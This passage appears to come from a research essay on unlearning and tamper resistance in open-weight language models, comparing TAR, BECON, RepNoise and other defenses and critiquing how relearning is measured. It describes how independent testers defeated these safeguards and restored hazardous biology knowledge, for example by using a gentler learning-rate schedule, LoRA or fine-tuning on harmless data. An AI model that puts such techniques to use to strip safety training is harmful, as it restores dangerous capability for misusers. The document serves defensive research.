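In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, for example on hazardous text. At intervals, the algorithm computes the tamper-resistance loss $L_{TR}$, which is low when the attack is failing. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the next attack is less successful. An exact calculation would require tracing how each original weight affects all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with 8 billion parameters. TAR instead takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack had shifted the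 model by a fixed amount.

The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the internal activations on that text away from their values before the main phase. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop ran for 750 steps.

The choice of $L_{TR}$ was crucial. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack and then quickly fell again. Training had improved the score by raising the loss at the start of the attack, while leaving the later steps almost unaffected. This is a small Goodhart effect within a single training run, and the researchers noticed it because they plotted the loss at every step of the attack as well as the overall score.

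The solution was to reward high entropy after the attack. Entropy is highest when a model is purely guessing, giving every possible next word the same probability. The aim was to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value". With this objective, the simulated attack eventually failed from start to finish.

The flat curve is itself suspicious, because missing knowledge can't explain such a high loss after so much training on biology text. In a test lasting 1,000 steps, far more than the 64 used in training, the loss on this kind of text never fell below 7. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (roughly, the next word) a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model that knew English but no biology would do far better, since most of the words in a biology paper are ordinary ones.

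### What TAR left in the model

On Llama 3 8B, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks on the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy after the attacks averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also reduced general knowledge, lowering accuracy on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

They also tried leaving out each phase of the method in turn. The results for biology come close to separating suppression from obstruction.

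| Training | General accuracy before attack | Biology accuracy before attack | Biology accuracy after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Conventional safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The safeguard alone reduced accuracy almost to chance, but attacks restored most of it, as expected when knowledge is suppressed. Training against simulated attacks had nearly the opposite effect. The model still answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly, 22 points above chance, so it retained much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning then lowered its accuracy to 35.5%, almost the same as with the full method. The resistance therefore did not depend on removing the knowledge.

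Much of this resistance is probably explained by collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities under attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when accuracy on hazardous questions stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. They consider this acceptable, and Rosati and colleagues similarly count a collapse as successful resistance. But if a model only lacked some knowledge of biology, it should be possible to train it on biology without making it worse at other subjects.

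The obstacle did not block all fine-tuning. After training on economics texts, the TAR model for biology improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its score on the hazardous questions rose by only two points. The learning rate was a tenth of the lower of the two rates used in most of the attacks, so this is a weak test of whether the obstacle is selective.

How long the resistance lasted also depended on the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of these attacks (the inner loop) from 8 to 64 steps, and longer ones produced a longer plateau in later tests. They also tested attacks that train on harmless data before hazardous data. Accuracy after these attacks reached 58.7% when the simulation left out similar attacks, and 29.7% when it included them. They reasonably present this as a way to patch weaknesses, but we would also expect this result if the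 obstacles were fitted to particular training procedures.

### Steep valleys and flat plains

Work on model immunization, which aims to make a model hard to fine-tune on one task but not on others, explicitly targets the shape of the loss. Zheng and colleagues define an immunized model by three conditions. The condition number for the unwanted task must be much larger than it would be on the raw data, the one for the wanted task must be no larger, and performance on the wanted task must stay about the same. None of these conditions requires the model to lose information.

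Their training objective has a term for each condition. The term that raises the condition number is

$$R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2\right)}$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average squared singular value of the matrix of curvatures and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. If the singular values are 1 and 3, $R_{\text{ill}}$ is 0.5. If they are 1 and 10, it is about 0.04. Minimizing it therefore drives them apart, and Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on this term always raises the condition number.

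On the house-sale data, this term alone raised the condition number for sale price 90-fold, but it also raised the one for lot area 72-fold. Adding the terms that protect the wanted task gave the more selective result described earlier.

Zheng and colleagues also immunized image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, against learning to recognize car models. In a vision transformer, the condition number for the car task rose about eightfold and the one for ImageNet fell by about two thirds. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In a smaller network, ResNet18, the condition number for cars rose only 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In these tests, the simulated misuser trained only a new final layer, which is a much weaker form of relearning than fine-tuning the whole network.

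Nguyen and colleagues adapted this approach to Llama 2 and found no benefit. On all three fine-tuning tasks, the immunized model ended up slightly more harmful than one with ordinary safety training. Their explanation relies on the objection that a slow upper bound does not imply slow learning. The same objection applies to relearning convergence delay, since raising an upper bound on the delay doesn't necessarily increase the delay itself.

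Their own method, BECON, therefore adds flat regions. During training it takes one small trial step of length $\rho$ in the direction that most reduces the harmful loss $L_H$, and penalizes the improvement:

$$L_H(\theta) - L_H\left(\theta - \rho \frac{\nabla L_H}{\|\nabla L_H\|}\right) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla L_H\|$$

A small improvement means a small slope, which gives gradient descent little to follow. Two further terms raise the condition number. Calculating it exactly is impossible at this scale, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and uses the groups' largest and smallest squared gradients in place of the extreme curvatures. In a check on one component of a much smaller model, the condition number rose during training.

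To test relearning, Nguyen and colleagues unlearned the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B using negative preference optimization (NPO), with and without the BECON terms. NPO treats the forget set as examples of what not to say. After three passes through the relearning data, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone and was still 26% with BECON. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. BECON slowed relearning a great deal, but 60 examples still brought some of the knowledge back.

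The researchers ran a separate, more intensive test on harmful requests, using a Llama 2 model they had trained to refuse them. After 5 passes of harmful fine-tuning, the BECON model gave harmful answers to 1% of test prompts. That rose to 27% after 20 passes and 53% after 100, close to the 55% for TAR. The researchers say BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it."

The BECON terms reward a small slope and a large condition number, and the simplest reading of these results is that they produced both. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe the outcome as a safe model surrounded by a flat and badly conditioned loss. Deleting the knowledge might also flatten the slope, but they didn't test for that.

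### Layered unlearning

A developer can also make a model more resistant to relearning by stacking several suppressors, without changing the curvature. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian et al., 2025) divides the forget set into $k$ parts and unlearns it in $k$ stages. Stage $i$ trains the model to unlearn the first $i$ parts and keep the remaining parts.

Suppose the data to be forgotten has two parts, A and B. The first stage suppresses A while preserving B, so that suppression has to be specific to A. The second stage suppresses both. Fine-tuning the model on B should then undo the suppression that A and B share, but nothing in that training rewards undoing the earlier suppression of A alone. Qian and colleagues found that layering suppression this way made several unlearning methods more robust to relearning on part of the forgotten data.

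This is close to the case Deeb and Roger warned about, and a held-out-facts test that trains the model on B and evaluates it on A could miss it. Splitting the facts at random should help, because the training set would then include facts from both parts and fine-tuning would have to undo both layers.

### The selection argument

These results fit a general argument about what the objective rewards. Suppose that training minimizes

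$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \beta D(\theta)$$

where $D$ is the relearning delay in a simulated attack and $\beta$ is its weight. The delay depends only on how the loss changes during the attack. A hundred extra steps are worth the same whether the knowledge is missing or the optimizer is struggling, so training will tend toward whichever change buys more delay for each unit of retain loss. If removal adds 100 steps and raises the retain loss by 0.05, while obstruction adds 100 steps and raises it by 0.01, obstruction is the better bargain by a factor of five.

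Obstruction can also stop the gradient from pushing the model toward removing the knowledge, even when removal would be easy. Once the simulated attack fails from beginning to end, deleting the knowledge can't make it fail more thoroughly.

In language models, obstruction usually seems easier to achieve than removal, with less loss of general performance. SpecDef lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most one point. BECON lowered MMLU accuracy by half a point, though it lowered scores on two other benchmarks by about four or five points. There are no comparable figures for removal, but Deeb and Roger found that RMU left most of the knowledge recoverable even at a strength that ruined performance on retained material. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning suppressed a behavior long before it erased the underlying representation, which also suggests that removal is harder. Obstruction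 can still reduce performance substantially, as TAR did by more than ten points.

The argument can be tested against the alternative that training removes the knowledge. If training had removed it, resistance should carry over to other optimizers and longer attacks, and a relearning attempt should leave the model's other abilities largely intact. In TAR, resistance varied with the length and kind of the simulated attacks, general accuracy was low after failed attacks, and a model that openly displayed its knowledge resisted about as well as one that hid it. The early-steps result supports the argument most directly, because training raised the score in a way that plainly left relearning possible. The evidence from language models supports the argument fairly well, although most of it comes from one method.

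The image classifiers are the main evidence against treating it as a law. They behaved much like retrained models, and their relearning delays did not generally exceed those of retrained models. But although Tran and Woo chose the update rule, a combination of gradient ascent and weight decay, with the delay in mind, the rule never computed the delay. The optimizer therefore could not search for easier ways to increase it, which may be why the result looks more like removal.

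### What would make removal cheaper

In the selection argument, weight decay could shift the balance toward removal because it penalizes keeping any information that the retain set does not need. Forgotten knowledge then fades unless something restores it. A forget set that shares little with the retain set should also help, because deleting it would do less damage to everything else.

Another option is to make obstruction harder. The retain loss in TAR measures how well the model currently performs on harmless text, but not how well it can still learn. A developer could add a requirement that fine-tuning on related harmless subjects stays fast. This might work if the limit that Zheng and colleagues found for tasks with similar data carries over from their linear setting to language models. It would then be harder to obstruct the learning of hazardous biology in a model that must still learn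 ordinary cell biology quickly. Developers could also stop rewarding delay beyond what a retrained model shows, since removal can't account for the excess.

Judging whether any of this works requires measuring what knowledge the weights still hold, but the main experiments in these papers mostly measured something else. Tran and Woo came closest with their retrained models, but they compared outputs and relearning curves without examining the weights for traces of the forget set. Zheng et al. and Nguyen et al. measured condition numbers, which describe the obstacle to relearning rather than the remaining knowledge. Tamirisa et al. measured accuracy after attack, and their clearest evidence about remaining knowledge came from a model they trained only to show why the first phase of TAR was necessary.

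## What happens when slow relearning decides which methods are accepted?

When researchers select methods that slow relearning on a particular test, they tend to select ones that slow it only on that test. This can happen even if nobody trains a model against the test. Independent researchers have retested several published methods and found them much less resistant than the original papers reported. Part of that gap comes from errors and omissions in the original tests, and the published evidence doesn't show how much comes from selection.

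### Selection without training

Researchers usually publish the version of a method that did best, reviewers favor papers with strong results, and developers adopt the methods with the best published scores. All three groups discard methods whose models relearned quickly on the tests in use. The remaining methods include any that removed the knowledge and any that just happen to slow relearning on those particular tests.

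Suppose researchers propose 100 methods. Five remove the knowledge, ten obstruct the fine-tuning run that serves as the test, and 85 only suppress the knowledge. The 85 fail and the other 15 pass. Methods that obstruct fine-tuning were a tenth of those proposed but are two thirds of those accepted. If the next 100 proposals build on the accepted methods, obstruction will probably be more common among them even before they are tested.

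Luck has a similar effect. Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. If a defense fails in 90% of runs, a team that builds ten versions of it and tests each one once has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of seeing at least one survive. If the team runs each test five times and counts the worst result, that chance falls to about one in 10,000.

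### Two defenses retested

The best-documented case is in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which retested two defenses, TAR and RepNoise, on the models their developers had released. TAR trains against simulated attacks, while RepNoise pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions toward random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

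For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the original model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples because the original code always used the same order. They ran each attack five times with different seeds. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2. The published results were within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate for one ordering of the data but a poor guide to the worst case.

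The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each. All three fine-tuned the whole model on biology text for 1,000 steps. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. Those figures were also within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the original model's 71%. TAR's code did shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could restore a fixed order or override the chosen seed.

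The choice of trainer, the program that carries out the fine-tuning, also mattered. The developers of each defense had written their own. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, the attacks succeeded more consistently against both defenses, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. RepNoise's original trainer had mistakenly computed the loss on the questions and on the blank padding that makes all examples the same length, as well as on the answers. Correcting this was part of what made the attack stronger.

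The RepNoise evaluation had a second mistake. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data the developers had used to train and attack the defense. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with separate data and found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

Both defenses also failed when the fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten material. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. Fine-tuning TAR only on its retain set restored much of its accuracy on the biology questions. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the data should not have been able to teach the model what it then got right, so the weights probably still held the knowledge.

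### Why TAR resisted some attacks

Some of the original attacks on TAR did often fail, and Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size at every step to find out why. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model.

To check this, they used a gentler learning-rate schedule (the plan for how the learning rate changes during training), which made the first steps much smaller. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the model consistently recovered most of its accuracy on the biology questions with about the same total computation as before.

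A lack of knowledge can't explain this pattern, because a model that had lost the facts would still have to learn them, however carefully training began. The pattern fits obstruction much better, particularly the kind in which high curvature makes ordinary step sizes too large.

It also casts doubt on TAR's final training objective, which had seemed to stop simulated attacks from beginning to end. The later diagnosis suggests that this apparent resistance came mostly from the first steps. If they break the model, the rest of a 64-step attack will fail too, and the loss will be high throughout.

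### What the original tests missed

One of TAR's problems showed up without any fine-tuning. Its first released model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, where the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the chat format the model normally uses, and had people or GPT-4o read the answer from the full reply. Accuracy rose above 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge, and the standard test had not detected it.

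TAR's developers independently released a second model after discovering that biology text had contaminated the first model's retain set. The second model's accuracy stayed low in both formats, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less natural text. On harmless biology questions, the perplexity of the replies was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

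Both TAR models had also lost a great deal of general ability:

| Benchmark | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |

Scores fell by far the least on MMLU, the benchmark TAR's developers had used to check general ability in their work on hazardous knowledge. This could be another effect of selection, since a team that checks only MMLU will discard versions that score badly on it and keep versions that are damaged in other ways. A simpler explanation is that MMLU only requires a choice between four letters, while the other three benchmarks require written answers, and these models often wrote nonsense. Either way, a team that relied on MMLU would have accepted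 a model that could no longer do school mathematics.

### How the learning rate changes the verdict

Which methods pass can also depend on the test's settings. In the experiment that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues used several learning rates to fine-tune models protected by earlier methods. Each run again ended when the model reached 60% accuracy, when it collapsed, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for four of these models, with final accuracy in brackets.

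| Model | Lowest learning rate | Ten times the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 510 (31%) | 66 (64%) |
| RepNoise | 510 (47%) | 30 (63%) |
| RMU | 510 (56%) | 30 (63%) |
| Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | 93 (61%) | 20 (63%) |

At the lowest rate, TAR's accuracy barely rose over the whole run. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after about 66 steps, compared with 20 for the unprotected model. TAR still slowed relearning by a factor of about three, but it was far from stopping it.

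Suppose a reviewer accepted any method that kept accuracy below 60% for 500 steps of relearning. Of the nine earlier methods that Rosati and colleagues tested, seven would pass at the lowest learning rate and none would pass at ten times that rate. RMU would pass at the lowest rate even though accuracy had climbed to 56%, most of the way back to its original level.

Changing the learning rate affected the ranking of the methods less than it affected which ones were accepted. TAR and gradient difference resisted relearning most at both rates, and ELM resisted least or tied for least. A single learning rate may therefore be enough for a rough comparison of such methods, even when it greatly overstates how long each would last. The ranking might not stay as stable under much selection, because a developer who knew the rate in advance could favor versions that do well at it.

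### Published and independent results

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across the field. According to the paper, work on defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning *examples*, but the best methods last only several hundred *steps* when people other than the developers test them.

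These figures are closer than they look because one step normally uses many examples. In two of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues reran, each step used 64 examples, so 300 steps would cover about 19,000. The attacks on RepNoise used four examples per step, so 10,000 examples meant 2,500 steps. A reader needs the batch size to tell whether a developer and an independent tester disagree.

Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the February 2025 version, two months after the re-evaluation, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

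Averaging over attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The early version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, and the developers' own results showed that LoRA largely broke the defense. If those two attacks raised accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the level expected from guessing, the average would be only about 28%, even though an attacker could choose LoRA and reach 70%.

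Casper and colleagues add that the field has no standard set of tampering tests, and warn that this could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Without one, researchers who propose a new method usually also choose how to test it.

### Weak tests or selection?

A simpler explanation for all of this might be that the original tests were weak. A weak attack makes a defense look better than it is, whether or not anyone has selected for the weakness. This may be enough to explain the RepNoise results. The fixed data order, the faulty loss and the overlapping questions were ordinary mistakes, and correcting them removed the apparent protection.

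Weak attacks are a less convincing explanation for TAR's results. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same attacks on TAR and four other methods. The attacks often failed against TAR, where average accuracy on the biology questions was 35%, but they worked on the other four, where it returned to between 61% and 66%. If the attacks were weak in general, those four methods would have looked good too.

The most likely reason is that TAR was trained to resist similar attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that it was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates unlike those in training, and they attribute this to the choice of simulated attacks. Because TAR's training optimizes resistance directly, it is a poor case for studying selection alone.

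There is some evidence of selection too. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their test attacks early on, but added others that they found could break intermediate versions of the method. They also recommend measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a defense can resist. Adding attacks during development is a sensible way to improve a defense, and each one made the test harder. But it also made the test part of development, so the final score was no longer an independent measure of the finished model.

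Other results limit how much selection can explain, because researchers do publish failures and some published successes hold up. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and reports that neither it nor the earlier methods tested alongside it were robust to fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) reports reproducing a result for the defense T-Vaccine but finding no benefit from another defense, RSN-Tune, even with its original code. Qi and colleagues chose their two cases partly because the developers had stated their claims clearly, so the cases don't show how often accepted methods fail.

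A relearning test can also mislead when nobody has selected methods that exploit its weaknesses. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) compares two released models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The developers had filtered hazardous biology text out of one model's training data but not the other's. Under plain gradient descent on small batches, the unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 steps, and the filtered model after 150.

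They then rescaled some of the weights without changing either model's answers. This slowed the unfiltered model's relearning to 225 steps, which made it look more resistant than the filtered one, and sped up the filtered model's to 125. The ranking therefore depended on the scale of the weights, which has nothing to do with what the models know. The experiment shows that a single fixed test can rank two models wrongly even when neither was optimized to pass it. It doesn't prove that the original difference was an accident, because the researchers chose the scales to show this dependence and plain gradient descent is especially sensitive to scale.

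### How to detect selection

A gap between published and independent results isn't enough to show selection, because weak tests also produce one. The two explanations differ in what should happen as developers try more versions. Let $k$ be the number of versions from which a team picks the best, and define the gap as

$$g(k) = D_{\text{known}}(k) - D_{\text{unseen}}(k)$$

where $D_{\text{known}}$ is the relearning delay of the chosen model under the attack used to choose it. $D_{\text{unseen}}$ is the same model's delay under an attack that played no part in its training or selection. If the known attack is merely weak, the gap should be about the same whether the team tried one version or forty. If selection is at work, it should widen as $k$ grows.

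Suppose the known attack is weak, which adds 200 steps to every version's delay. Versions also differ in their resistance to both attacks and in their resistance to the known attack alone, each with a standard deviation of 50 steps. If these two differences are independent and normally distributed, then on average half of the winner's lead on the known attack will come from resistance that doesn't carry over to the other attack.

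| Versions tried | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 254 |
| 40 | 276 |

The 200 steps in the first row come entirely from the weak attack, and the growth after that comes from selection. Selection is the smaller problem in this example, but it could become much larger if a few versions obstructed the known attack completely. The normal distribution used here makes such extreme cases very rare.

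Researchers could run this experiment by training forty versions of one unlearning method, with different seeds and settings, and measuring each version's delay under both attacks. They could then draw random groups of different sizes, pick the version in each group that scores best on the known attack, and see whether the gap between its two delays grows with group size. Qi and colleagues tested finished models, so they could measure a gap but not its growth. Developers who had saved their intermediate versions could look for the same pattern in their own work. Selection would make scores on the known attacks rise faster from version to version than scores on attacks the developers had never used.

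## What should count as slow relearning, and compared with what?

Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only if the model keeps its general abilities during the attack and relearns at about the same speed as a reference model that was not trained on the forget set. If it relearns much more slowly than the reference, something in its weights is probably obstructing the optimizer. Checking all of this takes more than one score. The comparison also works better for knowledge than for behaviors such as reward hacking, which a model can learn quickly even if it was never trained on them before.

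### Scoring a relearning curve

A relearning test produces a curve of accuracy on the forgotten material against training steps. To compare models, researchers usually reduce the curve to one number. Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach 60% accuracy. Others report the accuracy after a fixed number of steps, or the area under the curve, which Tran and Woo used for their delay score.

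Suppose four models all start at 25% on a four-choice test, and a tester fine-tunes each one for 500 steps:

- The *suppressed* model climbs to 65% by step 50 and stays there.
- The *removed* model has nothing to recover. It learns the material from scratch and climbs steadily to 45% by step 500.
- The *delayed* model still holds everything, but an obstacle keeps it at 25% until step 600.
- The *collapsed* model breaks in the first few steps and guesses from then on.

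| Model | Steps to 60% | Accuracy at step 500 | Average accuracy over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 44 | 65% | 63% |
| Removed | Not reached | 45% | 35% |
| Delayed | Not reached | 25% | 25% |
| Collapsed | Not reached | 25% | 25% |

All three scores expose the suppressed model. But the delayed and collapsed models do at least as well as the removed model on every score, and better on two. A developer who chose the model with the best scores would therefore never choose the one that had lost the knowledge.

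Each score also misses something. A threshold doesn't count recovery below it, so a model that stalls at 59% passes. Accuracy at the end of the attack doesn't show when the knowledge returned, so a model that resisted for 400 steps can score the same as one that relearned at step 50. The area doesn't separate how late the knowledge returned from how much of it returned. A model that stays at 25% for 375 steps and then jumps to 65% averages 35%, the same as the removed model, even though it has recovered everything.

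The spacing of measurements also limits which differences in relearning speed a test can detect. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that learned one language and were then converted to another. The paper measures each model's accuracy every 100 steps as it relearns the first language, and interpolates to estimate when accuracy crosses a threshold. That spacing is fine for slow relearning, but the fastest runs in Rosati and colleagues' tests took about 26 steps, and measurements 100 steps apart would not distinguish them from runs three times as long.

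### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that penalizes collapse. They track a model's safety, which is the share of WMDP biology questions it gets wrong, and its capability, which is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral multiplies the two at each step and adds up the products over an attack of $T$ steps:

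$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

In practice they fine-tune for 500 steps and test the model every 100 steps. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack rather than totals.

Multiplying before averaging matters because it lowers the score of a model whose safety and capability are high at different times. Suppose model A has a safety of 0.6 and a capability of 0.6 throughout the attack. Model B has a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.3 in the first half, and the reverse in the second half. Both models average 0.6 on each measure, so multiplying the averages would give 0.36 for both. The integral gives 0.36 for A but only 0.27 for B.

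TAR came last of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested. Its average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. (The paper gives its overall score as 0.145 in a table and 0.161 in the text. The next-lowest score was 0.194, so TAR is last either way.)

A model that guessed at random would get 75% of the questions wrong and score 0.75 for safety. TAR got about 92% wrong, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, consistent with the gibberish that Qi and colleagues found. Because the safety score is an error rate, gibberish raises it, and only the capability term corrects for this.

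The integral has no such correction for delay. The delayed model in the earlier example would lose nothing in 500 steps and would outscore the model whose knowledge was removed. The score also depends on how much biology the model knew before the attack and how capable it was to begin with, neither of which is relearning. Eight of the eleven models had no tamper defense, and two of those eight ranked first and second. The best defended model, a version of Llama 3 8B, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Halving the examples per step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, so the 0.005 difference between the two models means very little.

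The integral may be useful for deciding which model to release. To check whether unlearning removed something, it seems better to plot safety and capability separately and treat a collapsed run as inconclusive, because we can't tell what a broken model had retained.

### Equal starting accuracy

Models can also differ in accuracy before the attack starts. A common remedy is to report how much relearning raises accuracy, but this can overstate or understate a model's resistance.

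Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* when they tested minor component unlearning (MCU). They found that most unlearning changes a model's activations along the few directions in which they already vary most, and that relearning quickly reverses these changes. MCU makes its changes along the many directions with little variation. They added MCU to an existing combination of methods and ran Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B, recording each model's highest smoothed accuracy during relearning.

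| Test | Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Dates of events | Without MCU | 32.7% | 39.4% | 6.7 |
| Dates of events | With MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 5.0 |

On the cybersecurity questions, the gap exaggerated MCU's benefit. MCU cut the gap by 11.3 points, but half of that came from its higher starting accuracy. On the dates, the gap hid most of the benefit. MCU cut it by only 1.7 points, even though it lowered accuracy after relearning by 8.5 points.

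A starting accuracy of 20.2% is also below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score reliably below chance only if something in it steers it away from the right answers. When such a model rises from 20% to 25%, it has stopped avoiding the right answers, but its accuracy is still no better than guessing. The gap still includes those five points as relearning.

For a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning and ran the relearning test on all of the copies. They compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning, about 23%, and similar losses on ordinary text. Relearning raised accuracy to 38.9% on cybersecurity and 29.6% on biology without MCU, and to 32.6% and 25.4% with it. MCU therefore still showed a benefit after matching, but the samples were small, since the held-out fifth of the questions was only about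 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology.

When matched copies aren't available, a statistical adjustment can partly replace them. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares models that had once learned a set of facts with controls that had not. The first group had a head start, so the paper uses a regression to estimate the group's advantage on facts where it had none. The advantage remained in all three runs. The paper notes that such an estimate can involve extrapolating beyond the data.

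Matching the starting point makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't show why one model relearned less. Xiao and colleagues' own theory leaves room for delay. In their simplified model, the share of a change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If relearning reverses half of a change in 10 steps along one direction, it needs 1,000 steps along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. That is slow reversal, which a longer attack could overcome.

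They also argue that the low-variance directions hold details specific to single examples, so training on some facts can't restore the others, no matter how long the training lasts. This might be true, but as Deeb and Roger warned, a method that only hid each fact in a different place could give the same result.

### The reference model

Comparing unlearned models with each other can show which one relearns most slowly, but not whether it relearns slowly enough. A reference model provides a baseline for judging that.

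The clearest use of a reference model is in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained a bilingual model to copy the outputs of an English-only reference model, a method called distillation. The bilingual model copied them almost perfectly but still relearned Korean much faster than the reference learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same rate as the reference.

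Both copies learned to match the same teacher's outputs closely, but only one started with the weights of a model that had learned Korean. Its faster relearning is therefore hard to explain except by leftover knowledge. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the reference model had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. They used the most successful learning rate at each point of the attack, so a poor choice of rate can't explain the result either.

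A developer who already had a perfect reference model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers and distilled them into randomly initialized models. These copies relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference. Their resistance depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU damaged addition and subtraction more than the best alternative did and left more of the model's ability to multiply and divide intact, and the copy distilled from it was less resistant.

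They also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation, instead of starting from scratch. To score it, they placed each model on a scale between plain unlearning and the reference:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. If the unlearned model recovers to 60%, the reference reaches 20% and the UNDO model reaches 30%, the score is 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train one.

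This scale is more informative than a count of steps because both of its ends have a meaning, but it requires a reference model. Lee and colleagues could train theirs because the models were tiny. For their WMDP tests they used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Building a reference for it would have required repeating its pretraining without the hazardous text, so they could only compare UNDO with other methods. UNDO improved resistance but lowered the MMLU score by almost five points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

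### A reference model for hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained reference models at a more realistic size. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and this excluded 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general performance.

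The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards applied after pretraining. The test ended at 10,000 steps, so that is a lower limit on how long the models could resist.

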